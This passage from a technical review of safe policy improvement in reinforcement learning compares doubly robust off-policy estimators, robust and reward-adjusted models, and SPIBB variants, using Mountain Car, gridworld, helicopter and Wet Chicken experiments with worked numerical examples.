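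Thomas and colleagues use the likelihood of drift to argue for the approximate bounds. They reason that if the assumption of a constant environment is already false, also assuming that a large sample's mean is normally distributed may matter little. This is a good reason not to accept a much looser bound for an exact guarantee that won't hold exactly anyway. However, the capped inequality happens to be loose enough that its bound can still hold after a small drop in performance, while BCa has little slack.

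Over many rounds of improvement, Daedalus may converge to a policy that nearly always takes the same action in each situation. If the environment then changes and another action becomes better, the new data contain hardly any examples of it. A policy that favours that action then has very large importance weights, and its lower bound stays low. Thomas suggests keeping some randomness in the policy for this reason, but leaves designing such a method to future work.

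## Varying the strictness of the bound in Mountain Car

The experiments in the previous section fixed the error probability at 0.05, so they can't tell us what a looser or stricter bound would have done. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the strictness, again in Mountain Car. Their rule picks the policy with the highest value of

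V̂(π) − C·s(π)

and keeps the behaviour policy if no candidate's score exceeds that policy's value. With C = 0, this is the mean objective plus a fallback, and C = 1.645 again gives a 95% bound for a single policy. Jiang and Li applied the rule with two estimators, per-decision importance sampling and their own *doubly robust* estimator.

### A prediction plus a correction

A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction of a policy's value and corrects it with logged data. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) traces the idea to statistical work on incomplete data, beginning in 1976. Dudík and colleagues applied it to one-step decisions in 2011, and Jiang and Li extended it to sequences of decisions.

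In the one-step case, let R̂(s, a) be the model's predicted reward for action a in situation s, and let M(s) be the average of those predictions when the new policy π chooses the action. A logged observation of s, a and a reward r then gives the estimate

M(s) + [π(a|s)/β(a|s)] · [r − R̂(s, a)],

where β is the behaviour policy. The second term is the model's error on that observation, multiplied by the importance weight. The analyst averages these estimates over the log.

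Suppose β chooses actions a and b with equal probability, while π chooses a 90% of the time and b otherwise. Action a succeeds 70% of the time and b 40%, so the true value of π is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67. A flawed model predicts success rates of 60% and 50%, which gives a value of 0.59. On average, a does 0.10 better than the model predicts and b does 0.10 worse. The importance weights are 1.8 for a and 0.2 for b, so the average correction is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08. Adding this to 0.59 gives the true value, 0.67.

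Now suppose the model is right but the analyst has the wrong action probabilities, and believes that β chose action a 60% of the time. The weights become 1.5 and 0.25. The rewards differ from the predictions only by chance, so the errors average zero for each action. They still average zero when multiplied by the wrong weights, so the average estimate is still 0.67.

| What is wrong | Model alone | Importance sampling alone | Doubly robust |
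|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The model | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The action probabilities | 0.67 | 0.575 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.575 | 0.6525 |

The name "doubly robust" refers to these two chances of being right. If the analyst estimates both the rewards and the action probabilities from data, the property holds only in the limit of a large sample. Jiang and Li assume the probabilities are known, so importance sampling is already unbiased, and they use the model only to reduce the variance.

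In the example, a single observation has a variance of 0.69 with importance sampling and 0.36 with the doubly robust estimator, even with the flawed model. Importance sampling multiplies the whole reward by a variable weight, while the doubly robust estimator multiplies only the part the model failed to predict. A perfect model would reduce the variance only to 0.35, because success and failure would still be random. If a always gave a reward of 0.70 and b always gave 0.40, the variance would be 0.35 with importance sampling and 0.01 with the doubly robust estimator using the flawed model.

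A bad enough model increases the variance. If it predicts that a always fails and b always succeeds, the variance is 0.82, although the estimate is still unbiased.

To keep the estimate unbiased, the analyst must fit the model on data not used for the correction. Otherwise the correction relies on errors that the model was already fitted to reduce. The new policy must also be independent of the correction data, but it can come from the same training set as the model. This suits policy selection, where the analyst has already set aside data for training the candidate policies.

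### Sequences of decisions

For a trajectory, Jiang and Li apply the one-step formula at every step, working backwards from the end. Let Q̂(s, a) be the model's prediction of all the remaining rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, and let M(s) be the average of Q̂ over the actions of π. The estimate from step t onwards is

Dₜ = M(sₜ) + ρₜ · [rₜ + γ·Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)],

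where ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at that step and γ is the discount factor. After the last step D is zero, and D₁ is the estimate for the whole trajectory. If the model predicts zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

The coin-flip example of the previous section illustrates how much a model can help. The return there is the share of steps on which the action was a, and π chooses a 90% of the time. Suppose the model predicts 90% of the true reward for a, and for b, which earns nothing, 10% of the reward for a. It then predicts a value of 0.82 instead of 0.90. To reach a standard error of 0.05, the analyst needs about this many trajectories:

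| Steps | Whole-trajectory importance sampling | Per-decision importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 | 4,900 | 45 |
| 20 | 7.7 million | 191,000 | 1,700 |

The doubly robust estimator needs about a hundred times less data than the per-decision estimator, but the amount it needs still grows exponentially with the number of steps because it also multiplies importance weights across steps. Here, only a perfect model would leave no errors for those weights to multiply.

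Jiang and Li prove that the model affects the variance only through its prediction errors. A perfect model removes the variance due to the choice of actions, but not the variance due to random rewards or random state changes. They also prove that when each state records the whole history and nothing further is assumed, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect model.

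Mountain Car is a favourable test because the car always responds to an action in the same way. Jiang and Li first compared the estimators' accuracy on it in more than 4,000 runs, using 5,000 trajectories to evaluate each policy. They mixed a trained policy with the behaviour policy in four proportions. With a suitable division of the data between model and correction, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than both per-decision importance sampling and its weighted version in all four cases. It usually beat them even when a constant guess replaced the fitted model. In a second task, sailing across a grid in random winds, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator in two of the four cases.

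Thomas and Brunskill (2016) extended the estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and often achieved mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than existing methods did. The original version is still used, for example in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

### Good candidates and poor candidates

In the selection experiment, the behaviour policy chose uniformly at random among three actions. Jiang and Li made each action last four times as long as usual, which shortened the task from about 400 steps to 100. They used datasets of 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 trajectories and generated the candidates from each one as follows:

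1. Set aside 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the data for training.
2. For each of these four splits, fit a model to the training data and compute the policy that is optimal according to the model.
3. Mix that policy with the behaviour policy in ten proportions, with the behaviour policy's share running from 0% to 90%.

This gave 40 candidates, which they scored on the data not used for training. They repeated the procedure with several values of C, including 0. In a parallel experiment, they instead computed the policy that minimised the predicted value in the second step, so that the candidates would be worse than the behaviour policy. For each dataset size, they measured the true value of the recommended policy minus that of the behaviour policy.

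With the good candidates, the doubly robust estimator led to much larger gains than importance sampling. Both estimators gave the best results with C = 0, except on very small datasets. Most trained policies were improvements, so caution mainly delayed their use. The exception for very small datasets is expected, because a policy trained on a handful of trajectories may be bad and its estimate is also unreliable.

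With the poor candidates, the order reversed, and the rule became less safe as C decreased. With 5,000 trajectories and the same C, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling. Jiang and Li conclude that it can directly replace importance sampling in safe policy improvement.

Importance sampling gained less because it could not accept policies very different from the behaviour policy. A deterministic trained policy has a ratio of 3 or 0 at every step, so its average squared weight triples with each step and reaches about 5 × 10⁴⁷ over the full 100 steps. For a mixture that is 90% behaviour policy, the average squared weight grows by only 2% per step and reaches about 7. Importance sampling can therefore evaluate mixtures close to the behaviour policy but not those far from it, which were usually better in this experiment.

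The two sets of candidates are extreme cases. With the poor set, the right decision is to keep the behaviour policy, so unlimited caution would be ideal. The boldest candidate in the good set is usually a safe choice. An analyst with a mixture of the two in unknown proportions can't determine the best C from either result. The measure of success combines how often the rule chose a bad policy with how bad that policy was, so it is not a violation rate.

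### How candidate quality and precision change the cost of caution

Suppose, as a simpler case, that an analyst has one candidate, which is either 0.05 better or 0.05 worse than the baseline, and that its estimate has a normally distributed error. She adopts the candidate if its estimate minus C standard errors exceeds the baseline's known value.

| Standard error | C | Good candidate accepted | Poor candidate accepted | Average gain if 90% of candidates are good | Average gain if 10% are good |
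|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.037 | −0.003 |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 26% | 0.4% | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 98% | 2.3% | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| 0.025 | 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | 0.029 | 0.003 |

With a standard error of 0.05, the mean objective improves performance three times as much as the 95% bound when 90% of candidates are good. When only 10% are good, the mean objective lowers performance on average, while the bound still yields a small gain. The two rules give equal gains when about 21% are good, so below that share the bound is the better choice even for someone who cares only about average performance. The share of good candidates is a prior over their values, so it is a form of the prior knowledge discussed in the first section.

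If the standard error is halved and 90% of candidates are good, the 95% bound lowers the average gain by 0.015 instead of 0.025. The analyst could also hold the risk constant and lower C. With the smaller standard error, C = 0.645 keeps the chance of accepting a poor candidate at 0.4%, and the rule accepts 91% of the good ones instead of 26%. A better estimator can provide this improvement without new data.

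*CASP* (2026), which deals with recommender systems that choose in two stages, gives a general limit on the cost of caution. Its rule maximises V(π) − λB(π), where B(π) is a penalty that is never negative and λ sets the strictness. Call the chosen policy π′ and the best policy π*. Since π′ has the highest score,

V(π′) − λB(π′) ≥ V(π*) − λB(π*),

and therefore V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ λB(π*). If the penalty is the standard error and λ is C, caution costs at most C standard errors of the best policy's estimate. Doubling the strictness doubles this limit, and halving the standard error halves it. The inequality uses true values, so it leaves out any loss from errors in the estimates themselves.

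*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses synthetic data to compare a lower-bound rule with a mean-maximising one and with the methods of Thomas and colleagues, while varying the gap between the baseline and the best policy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), covered in a later section, compares the mean objective with a lower-bound rule for choosing how many answers a language model should sample.

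### Risks that C does not measure

Jiang and Li's rule takes the highest of 40 scores and uses the same data to decide whether to fall back, without the separate final test that Thomas and colleagues use. This exposes it to the multiple-comparisons problem, which *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) calls a fundamental limitation of using such bounds to search for a policy.

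If all 40 candidates were exactly as good as the baseline and their errors were independent, at least one would pass with C = 1.645 in 87% of repetitions. Correcting for 40 comparisons would require C = 3.02. The true figure in Mountain Car is probably lower than 87%, because the candidates come in groups of ten that are mixtures of the same trained policy, and errors within a group are similar. *Policy Learning with Abstention* makes this correction for its own series of candidates, which range from policies that often abstain to ones that often override the baseline. *SNPL* (2025) first reduces the set of candidates and then computes joint bounds for those that remain.

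The doubly robust estimator also has a weakness when the log contains few examples of the actions a policy takes. Suppose π always takes an action that β takes once in 1,000 observations, and the log contains 200 observations of the same situation. The action has an 82% chance of never appearing in the log. If it doesn't appear, every weight is zero, so every observation gives the model's prediction and the measured standard error is zero. The "lower bound" then equals the prediction whatever the value of C. The estimator is still unbiased over many logs, but only because the correction gets a weight of 1,000 in the few logs where the action appears.

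Importance sampling also has a measured standard error of zero in this case, but its estimate is zero. Jiang and Li rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so zero is the worst possible value and the rule keeps the behaviour policy. The doubly robust estimator is only as safe as its model in this case. In Mountain Car, the model was conservative because it assigned the lowest reward to any action missing from its training data and predicted that the car would stay where it was.

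The poor candidates don't test this weakness well. Jiang and Li constructed them to have the lowest value according to a model fitted to the training data, and the doubly robust estimator can use that same model. When the logged data provide little correction, the estimate stays close to the model's prediction, which is correct that the policy is bad. A more dangerous candidate is a bad policy for which the model predicts a high value, as can happen when an analyst trains a policy to maximise the predictions of a model fitted to too little data.

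## Robust models and fallback to the baseline in gridworlds

One way to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a model of the environment is to work out how wrong the model could be and judge each policy by its value in the worst environment consistent with the data. Another is to let the new policy differ from the baseline only where data are plentiful. Small simulated grids suit this comparison because researchers can compute every policy's true value and repeat the selection thousands of times.

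### From counts to a set of plausible environments

Suppose an environment has S states and A actions. For each state s and action a, the analyst counts the observations, N(s, a), and estimates the probability of each next state as the fraction of those observations in which it occurred. If moving right from a square led to the next square in 70 of 100 observations, the estimate is 0.70. These probabilities and the average rewards make up the *estimated model*. Under the mean objective, the analyst picks the policy π with the highest value V̂(π) in this model.

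Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give each pair an error radius:

e(s, a) = √((2/N(s, a)) · ln(S·A·2^S/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true next-state probabilities is at most this radius for all state-action pairs at once. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.71 after 100 observations and 0.22 after 1,000. With 12 or fewer observations, the radius exceeds 2, the largest value the sum can take, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible transition probabilities.

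The *plausible set* contains every environment within these radii. If the true environment is in the set, a policy's lowest value across the set is a lower bound on its true value. This bound holds for all policies simultaneously, so the analyst can search among any number of them without dividing δ between them.

The bound is loose, though. Suppose an action reached the goal in 70% of 1,000 observations. With a radius of 0.22, the success probability in the worst environment is 0.11 lower, or 0.59. An ordinary 95% lower bound for that probability would be 0.68. The gap widens over many steps because the worst environment has the most harmful error at every state-action pair, whereas real sampling errors partly cancel.

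### Worst-case value and worst-case improvement

An analyst with a plausible set of environments can choose the policy with the highest *worst-case value*, which is a lower-bound objective, or the one with the highest *worst-case improvement*. The worst-case improvement is the smallest amount by which a policy beats the baseline when both run in the same plausible environment.

Petrik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-step example. In the first step, where the model is accurate, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline. Both policies then take the same action in the second step, which pays either −10 or +10. Add a third policy that avoids the second step and accepts a certain −5:

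| Policy | Value if the step pays −10 | Value if the step pays +10 | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| New policy | −9 | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Avoiding policy | −5 | −5 | −5 | −15 |

The new policy is better than the baseline by 1 in either environment, because both policies receive the uncertain payoff and it cancels in the difference. But that payoff largely determines the worst-case values, so the avoiding policy has the highest one even though it may be 15 worse than the baseline.

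The usual safety test for robust models accepts a policy only if its worst-case value exceeds the baseline's best-case value, which here would require −9 to exceed +10. The test would reject the avoiding policy, but it would also reject the new policy and even the baseline when compared with itself.

Maximising worst-case improvement needs no separate test because the baseline's improvement over itself is always zero, so the best policy's worst-case improvement can't be negative. The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose action a beats the baseline by 1 in one plausible environment and equals it in another, while action b does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees an improvement of zero, but choosing between them by a coin flip guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

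Worst-case improvement over the baseline is harder to compute than worst-case value. A computer can find a policy's worst-case value by working backwards, choosing for each state the transition probabilities that leave the least remaining value. To find the worst-case improvement, it needs a single environment that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. How much each policy loses from a change in one state depends on how often it reaches that state, and therefore on the probabilities in other states, so the probabilities can't be chosen separately for each state. Petrik and colleagues prove that maximising worst-case improvement is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Even computing the worst-case improvement of one given policy is NP-hard.

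Their approximation sets the error radius to zero for every action the baseline takes. The baseline then has the same value in every plausible environment, so the policy with the highest worst-case value also has the highest worst-case improvement, and a computer can find it quickly. The assumption is reasonable when the baseline generated the data, because the data then covers its actions best. In the two-step example, the approximation ignores the uncertainty about the shared second step and correctly picks the new policy.

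Petrik and colleagues tried this on a 36-state model of customers using a website. With few samples, the policy that was best in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline, while the approximation improved on the baseline and clearly beat the robust method with its safety test. The approximation also did best in most cases on a second problem, buying and selling electricity with a battery. But these results are averages of 40 runs for the website and only five for the battery, so they don't show how often the method fails badly.

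The approximation also fails if the baseline acts randomly. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that a baseline that takes every action with positive probability makes every radius zero. The approximation then becomes the mean objective.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid the NP-hard problem by restricting which policies the analyst may consider. Their method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), works as follows:

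1. Count the observations of each state-action pair.
2. Mark a pair as uncertain if it has fewer than N∧ observations, where N∧ is a threshold the analyst chooses.
3. Require the new policy to take each uncertain action with exactly the baseline's probability.
4. Among the policies that meet this requirement, find the one with the highest value in the estimated model.

In the last step, the computer starts with a permitted policy and evaluates it in the model. In each state, it then takes all the probability that the baseline gives to well-observed actions and assigns it to whichever of those actions has the highest estimated value. It repeats both operations until the policy stops changing. This takes barely longer than solving the model without the restriction.

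A looser variant lets the new policy take an uncertain action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. Laroche and colleagues give an example of one improvement step in a state with four actions, two of them uncertain:

| Action | Estimated value | Data | Baseline | SPIBB | Loose SPIBB | Mean objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | scarce | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | ample | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
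| 3 | 3 | ample | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | scarce | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The mean objective puts all the probability on action 4, which has the highest estimated value but little data. SPIBB keeps the baseline probabilities of actions 1 and 4 and moves the probability of action 2 to action 3. Loose SPIBB also drops action 1, because its estimated value is low. The average estimated value in this state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 with SPIBB, 3.2 with loose SPIBB and 4.0 with the mean objective.

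This scheme uses uncertainty to limit the choice of policies and the mean objective to choose among those that remain. It also falls back to the baseline separately for each action in each state. The high-confidence policy improvement of Thomas and colleagues instead accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole, so one poorly observed part of the environment can block an improvement everywhere else.

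The guarantee for SPIBB, but not for its loose variant, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ V(π₀) + [V̂(π) − V̂(π₀)] − (4·Vmax/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ)),

where π₀ is the baseline, γ is the discount factor and Vmax is the largest possible return in absolute value. The new policy is certain, at this confidence level, to be an improvement if the estimated gain in square brackets exceeds the last term. The proof treats the baseline's behaviour at uncertain pairs as if it were part of the environment, so the baseline must have generated the data.

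For a fixed Vmax, the error term grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead the policy plans, whereas importance sampling needs exponentially more data as the horizon lengthens. But the model-based guarantee applies only to a finite number of states, and its constants are enormous. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, Vmax = 1 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 20 observations gives an error term of 128, although no policy's value can exceed 1. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million observations. The experiments therefore show how a low threshold works in practice but don't test whether the guarantee is accurate.

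### The 5 × 5 gridworld

Laroche and colleagues used a grid of 25 squares in which the agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The reward shrinks by 5% with each move, so the baseline's value of 0.4 corresponds to roughly 18 moves and the optimal value of 0.6 to about ten.

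They generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories from the baseline, trained a policy with each method, and computed its true value. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the mean and the 1% CVaR, which is the average of the worst 1,000 results. The two can differ greatly. If 99% of runs gave a value of 0.55 and the rest gave zero, the mean would be 0.54 and the 1% CVaR would be zero.

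The mean objective beat the baseline on average but stayed well short of the optimum. It produced catastrophic policies fairly often, sometimes even with very large datasets, and its average performance did not rise steadily with more data. This happened because the baseline took some actions very rarely, so even a large dataset contained only one or two examples of them.

For instance, a move to the left goes right 5% of the time. If the log has only one example of moving left from a square, and that move went right, then moving left from that square always goes right in the estimated model. With five examples, the chance that most of them go the wrong way is about 0.1%. A threshold far too low for the formal guarantee can therefore still prevent many of these errors.

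More data can do harm at first. The researchers gave pairs missing from the log the lowest possible starting value, so policies chosen by the mean objective avoided them. Once such a pair appears in the log, the model uses its one observation without allowing for chance. This probably contributes to the uneven progress.

The robust method, which maximises worst-case value, did worse than the mean objective on average, and its 1% CVaR was too low to fit on the plot. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data was plentiful and the return was certain to be zero, and to ignore the goal, where the transitions were less certain. It behaved like the avoiding policy in the two-step example. These results leave out the safety test. With it, the method returned the baseline for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so it was safe but did not improve on the baseline at the dataset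 sizes in the benchmark.

A *reward-adjusted model* is a simpler way to be pessimistic. It subtracts a penalty from each pair's estimated reward, proportional to the pair's error radius, and is then solved as usual. Petrik and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, a policy's value in the adjusted model is a lower bound on its true value. This bound is never higher than the worst-case value over the plausible set, so the method is more conservative than the robust one.

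Laroche and colleagues calculated that the theoretical penalty in their gridworld was about 100/√N, where N is the number of observations of the pair. Even after 10,000 observations, this would cancel the reward for reaching the goal. They replaced 100 with an adjustable constant and found that 0.003 worked well. The agent avoided the goal at 0.004 or more, and the method behaved much like the mean objective at 0.002 or less.

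With the constant at 0.003, the reward-adjusted model and loose SPIBB had the best averages, and SPIBB's was slightly lower. But the reward-adjusted model had some catastrophic runs on small datasets despite its good average. Its penalty was too small to offset a large overestimate, because a state-action pair observed once loses only 0.003 each time the policy uses it. Loose SPIBB stayed above the baseline even on the 1% CVaR, where SPIBB again scored slightly lower than loose SPIBB. With a threshold of 20, both SPIBB methods were safe for all dataset sizes and still came close to the optimum on large ones.

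The ranking of the methods changed somewhat when a uniformly random policy generated the data. The mean objective was safe with 100 or more trajectories and no longer got worse with more data, since every action appeared often. The reward penalty brought no further benefit. Both versions of SPIBB remained the best methods, although they were not completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a threshold of 10 or less. SPIBB became slightly better than its loose variant. When the baseline generates the data, the actions it rarely takes tend to be bad, so dropping them usually helps, but an action's rarity in random data does not indicate that it is bad.

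### Varying the error probability of the high-confidence test

The same benchmark included the t-test version of high-confidence policy improvement. The method chose from eleven mixtures of a trained policy and the baseline, returning the one with the highest lower bound. Laroche and colleagues tried three estimators, including the doubly robust one, and error probabilities from 0.1 to 1. The choice of estimator made little difference.

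Setting δ = 1 gave the highest average but was very unsafe on small datasets. The best compromise was δ = 0.9, which the main comparison used. This setting was more cautious than the mean objective on small datasets, slightly better on large ones, and nearly safe by the 1% CVaR.

An error probability of 0.9 means a confidence level of 10%. By the formula that Laroche and colleagues give, this "lower bound" lies about 1.28 standard errors above the estimate, which corresponds to C = −1.28 in the Mountain Car experiments. Because this setting is less cautious than the mean objective, the benchmark does not show that a strict lower bound makes the method safe. Stricter settings gave a worse compromise on this task, as they did in Mountain Car with the good candidates.

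### Random environments with weak and strong baselines

To see whether the gridworld results were typical, Laroche and colleagues generated a new environment for each run. In the main experiment, each environment had 50 states and four actions, and each action led to one of four next states. Only reaching the hardest-to-reach state gave a reward. They set the baseline's value at a fraction η of the way from the value of a uniformly random policy to that of the optimal one, with η between 0.1 and 0.9.

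With the weak baseline (η = 0.1), the mean objective and the reward-adjusted model performed best both on average and in the worst-case runs. SPIBB and its loose variant were too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. The weak baseline was easy to beat, and because it acted very randomly, its data covered many actions. Both conditions favour the mean objective, while copying a poor baseline wherever data are scarce hurts performance.

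With the strong baseline, η = 0.9, loose SPIBB had the best average, followed by the reward-adjusted model, SPIBB and the mean objective, all fairly close together. The 1% CVaR separated them much more clearly, and only the two versions of SPIBB were safe. "Safe" here allows for a small loss. Laroche and colleagues still regard a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the optimum as a good result. When η = 0.9, that loss is 5% of the distance between the random policy and the optimal one.

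Across all values of η, the reward-adjusted model was unsafe when the baseline was strong or the dataset was small, while loose SPIBB with a suitable threshold was safe throughout. This fits the previous section's results with good and poor candidates, because changing a policy is more likely to make it worse when it is already good.

### The helicopter task and estimated baselines

In many tasks the agent never visits the same state twice, so every count would be one or zero. Laroche and colleagues extended SPIBB to such a task, in which a simulated helicopter must land near a corner without going too fast. The state is the helicopter's position and speed, and the policy chooses among nine directions of thrust. Landing earns a reward between −1 and 10, depending on the distance from the corner, and flying too fast ends the run with a reward of −1.

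A *pseudo-count* replaced each count. Every logged use of the action added between 0 and 1 to it, depending on how close the logged state was to the current one. A neural network estimated the values of the actions. With datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions and 300 runs for each size, the mean objective did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB beat the baseline on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and its 10% CVaR also beat the baseline's with a threshold of 8 or more.

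Randomness in training was a problem in addition to sampling error. When the researchers trained the network repeatedly on a single dataset, the mean objective produced very different policies from run to run. A bound that accounts only for randomness in the data would not cover this variation. SPIBB's results on that dataset were stable with a threshold of 4 or more.

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, but a log of decisions by doctors or call-centre staff doesn't contain them. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, therefore estimated the baseline from the log. In finite environments, they estimated the probability of an action in a state by dividing the number of times the log shows that action in that state by the number of visits to the state. For the helicopter task, they trained a neural network to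 predict the logged action.

They also tested *Soft-SPIBB*, which Nadjahi and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It replaces the threshold with an error budget ε for each state:

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε, where the sum runs over the actions.

Suppose a well-observed action has an error of 0.1 and a rare one an error of 1.0. Moving probability p from one to the other uses 1.1p of the budget, so a budget of 0.22 allows a shift of 0.2. SPIBB would allow no shift to or from the rare action.

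Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of each size and counted how often the trained policy beat the baseline's average score of 2.27. The share of runs that failed to do so is close to the violation rate:

| Method | Mean, 3,000 transitions | Failed to beat baseline | Mean, 10,000 transitions | Failed to beat baseline | 1% quantile, 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean objective | −0.77 | 99.9% | 0.25 | 92.4% | −1.00 |
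| Reward-adjusted model | 0.37 | 99.4% | 3.16 | 12.4% | 0.23 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 7.2% | 3.34 | 0.8% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 41.8% | 2.97 | 2.7% | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 1.0% | 3.54 | 0.0% | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 24.0% | 3.30 | 0.4% | 2.47 |

With 10,000 transitions, the reward-adjusted model had a higher mean than SPIBB with an estimated baseline. But it failed more than four times as often, and its worst 1% of runs scored below 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB. The evaluation is noisy, so these rates slightly overstate failure for policies that only match the baseline. By the same measure, the baseline fails to beat its own average half the time.

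Estimating the baseline hurt performance when there were only 3,000 transitions. The network's imitation of the baseline scored 1.47 on average, so it was a poor fallback. Even so, Soft-SPIBB's mean was higher than the true baseline's. In the random finite environments, using an estimated baseline slightly raised the average, but it made bad runs worse when there were few trajectories. The difference had mostly disappeared by about 100 trajectories.

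Simão and colleagues extend the guarantee to estimated baselines by adding a second error term,

(2·Rmax/(1 − γ)) · √((3·S·A + 4·ln(1/δ′))/(2n)),

where n is the number of trajectories and Rmax is the largest possible reward. The total error probability becomes δ + 2δ′. Raising N∧ does not reduce this term, because copying a wrong estimate of the baseline more faithfully doesn't make it right. With 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, a largest reward of 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the term is still about 16 after 2,000 trajectories. Part of the proof is also informal. It treats the estimated baseline as a policy that could have generated the log, although the estimate was fitted to that same log.

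### Which variants are provably safe

Nadjahi and colleagues claimed a guarantee for Soft-SPIBB too, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that it rests on a false assumption. The assumption limits how fast uncertainty can grow from one step to the next, by requiring the average error radius at the next state-action pair to be at most κ times the current one, for some constant κ below 1/γ.

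If an action leads to one of n states with equal probability, each of those states has on average only 1/n as many observations as the action. Since the radius is proportional to 1/√N, the average radius at the next step is at least √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, κ must be below 1.05, but two possible next states already require it to be at least 1.41. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the random environments and found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it for discount factors above 0.6.

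They repair the guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's choice of actions look at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the average logged return after each action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most ε·G/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible return in absolute value. The proof assumes the returns are independent, which is doubtful when they come from overlapping parts of one long trajectory. The repaired method, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, performed almost as well as Soft-SPIBB.

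Scholl and colleagues ran each method 10,000 times on the random environments and on Wet Chicken, a simulation in which a boater tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. Methods that penalise the estimated values of uncertain actions generally had the best averages, while those that restrict the set of policies, like SPIBB, had the best 1% CVaR, especially with little data. Several cautious methods also had a higher average than the mean objective, consistent with the shrinkage example in the first section.

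A loose version of Soft-SPIBB did best in the SPIBB family on both measures. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, and it has no guarantee. Even the methods with a guarantee used settings chosen for performance, including δ = 1 for Adv-Soft-SPIBB, which makes its guarantee empty.

In a separate test, Scholl and colleagues chose settings that made the guarantees meaningful. In Wet Chicken, the baseline scored 29.5 and the best possible score was 43.1. They set Adv-Soft-SPIBB to guarantee a score of at least 21.5, about 27% below the baseline. They computed its error radius once from Hoeffding's inequality and once from the empirical Bernstein inequality. They also ran DUIPI, a penalty method that subtracts a multiple of each action value's estimated standard deviation. DUIPI's guarantee is only approximate, because it assumes normal errors and ignores correlations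 between the estimates.

| Steps in the data | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding: 1% CVaR | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Bernstein: 1% CVaR | DUIPI: 1% CVaR | DUIPI: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The environment has only 25 states and five actions, yet none of the methods achieved much with 100,000 steps. Using the Bernstein inequality more than doubled Adv-Soft-SPIBB's gain over the baseline at a million steps. The settings allowed the bounds to fail in 1% of runs, but the bounds never failed, so the methods were still more cautious than the user asked for.

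Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB itself out of this test. They calculated that limiting its error term to 8 points would require a threshold of about 1.8 million observations per state-action pair, though their stated formula gives about 2.1 million. They had chosen a threshold of 7 for performance.

*Deep SPI* (2025) observes that the standard guarantees require error bounds for every state-action pair, which are typically intractable to compute in complex settings. The helicopter experiments avoided this by using pseudo-counts, but the finite-state guarantee does not cover them.

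## What theory proves about pessimism with logged decisions

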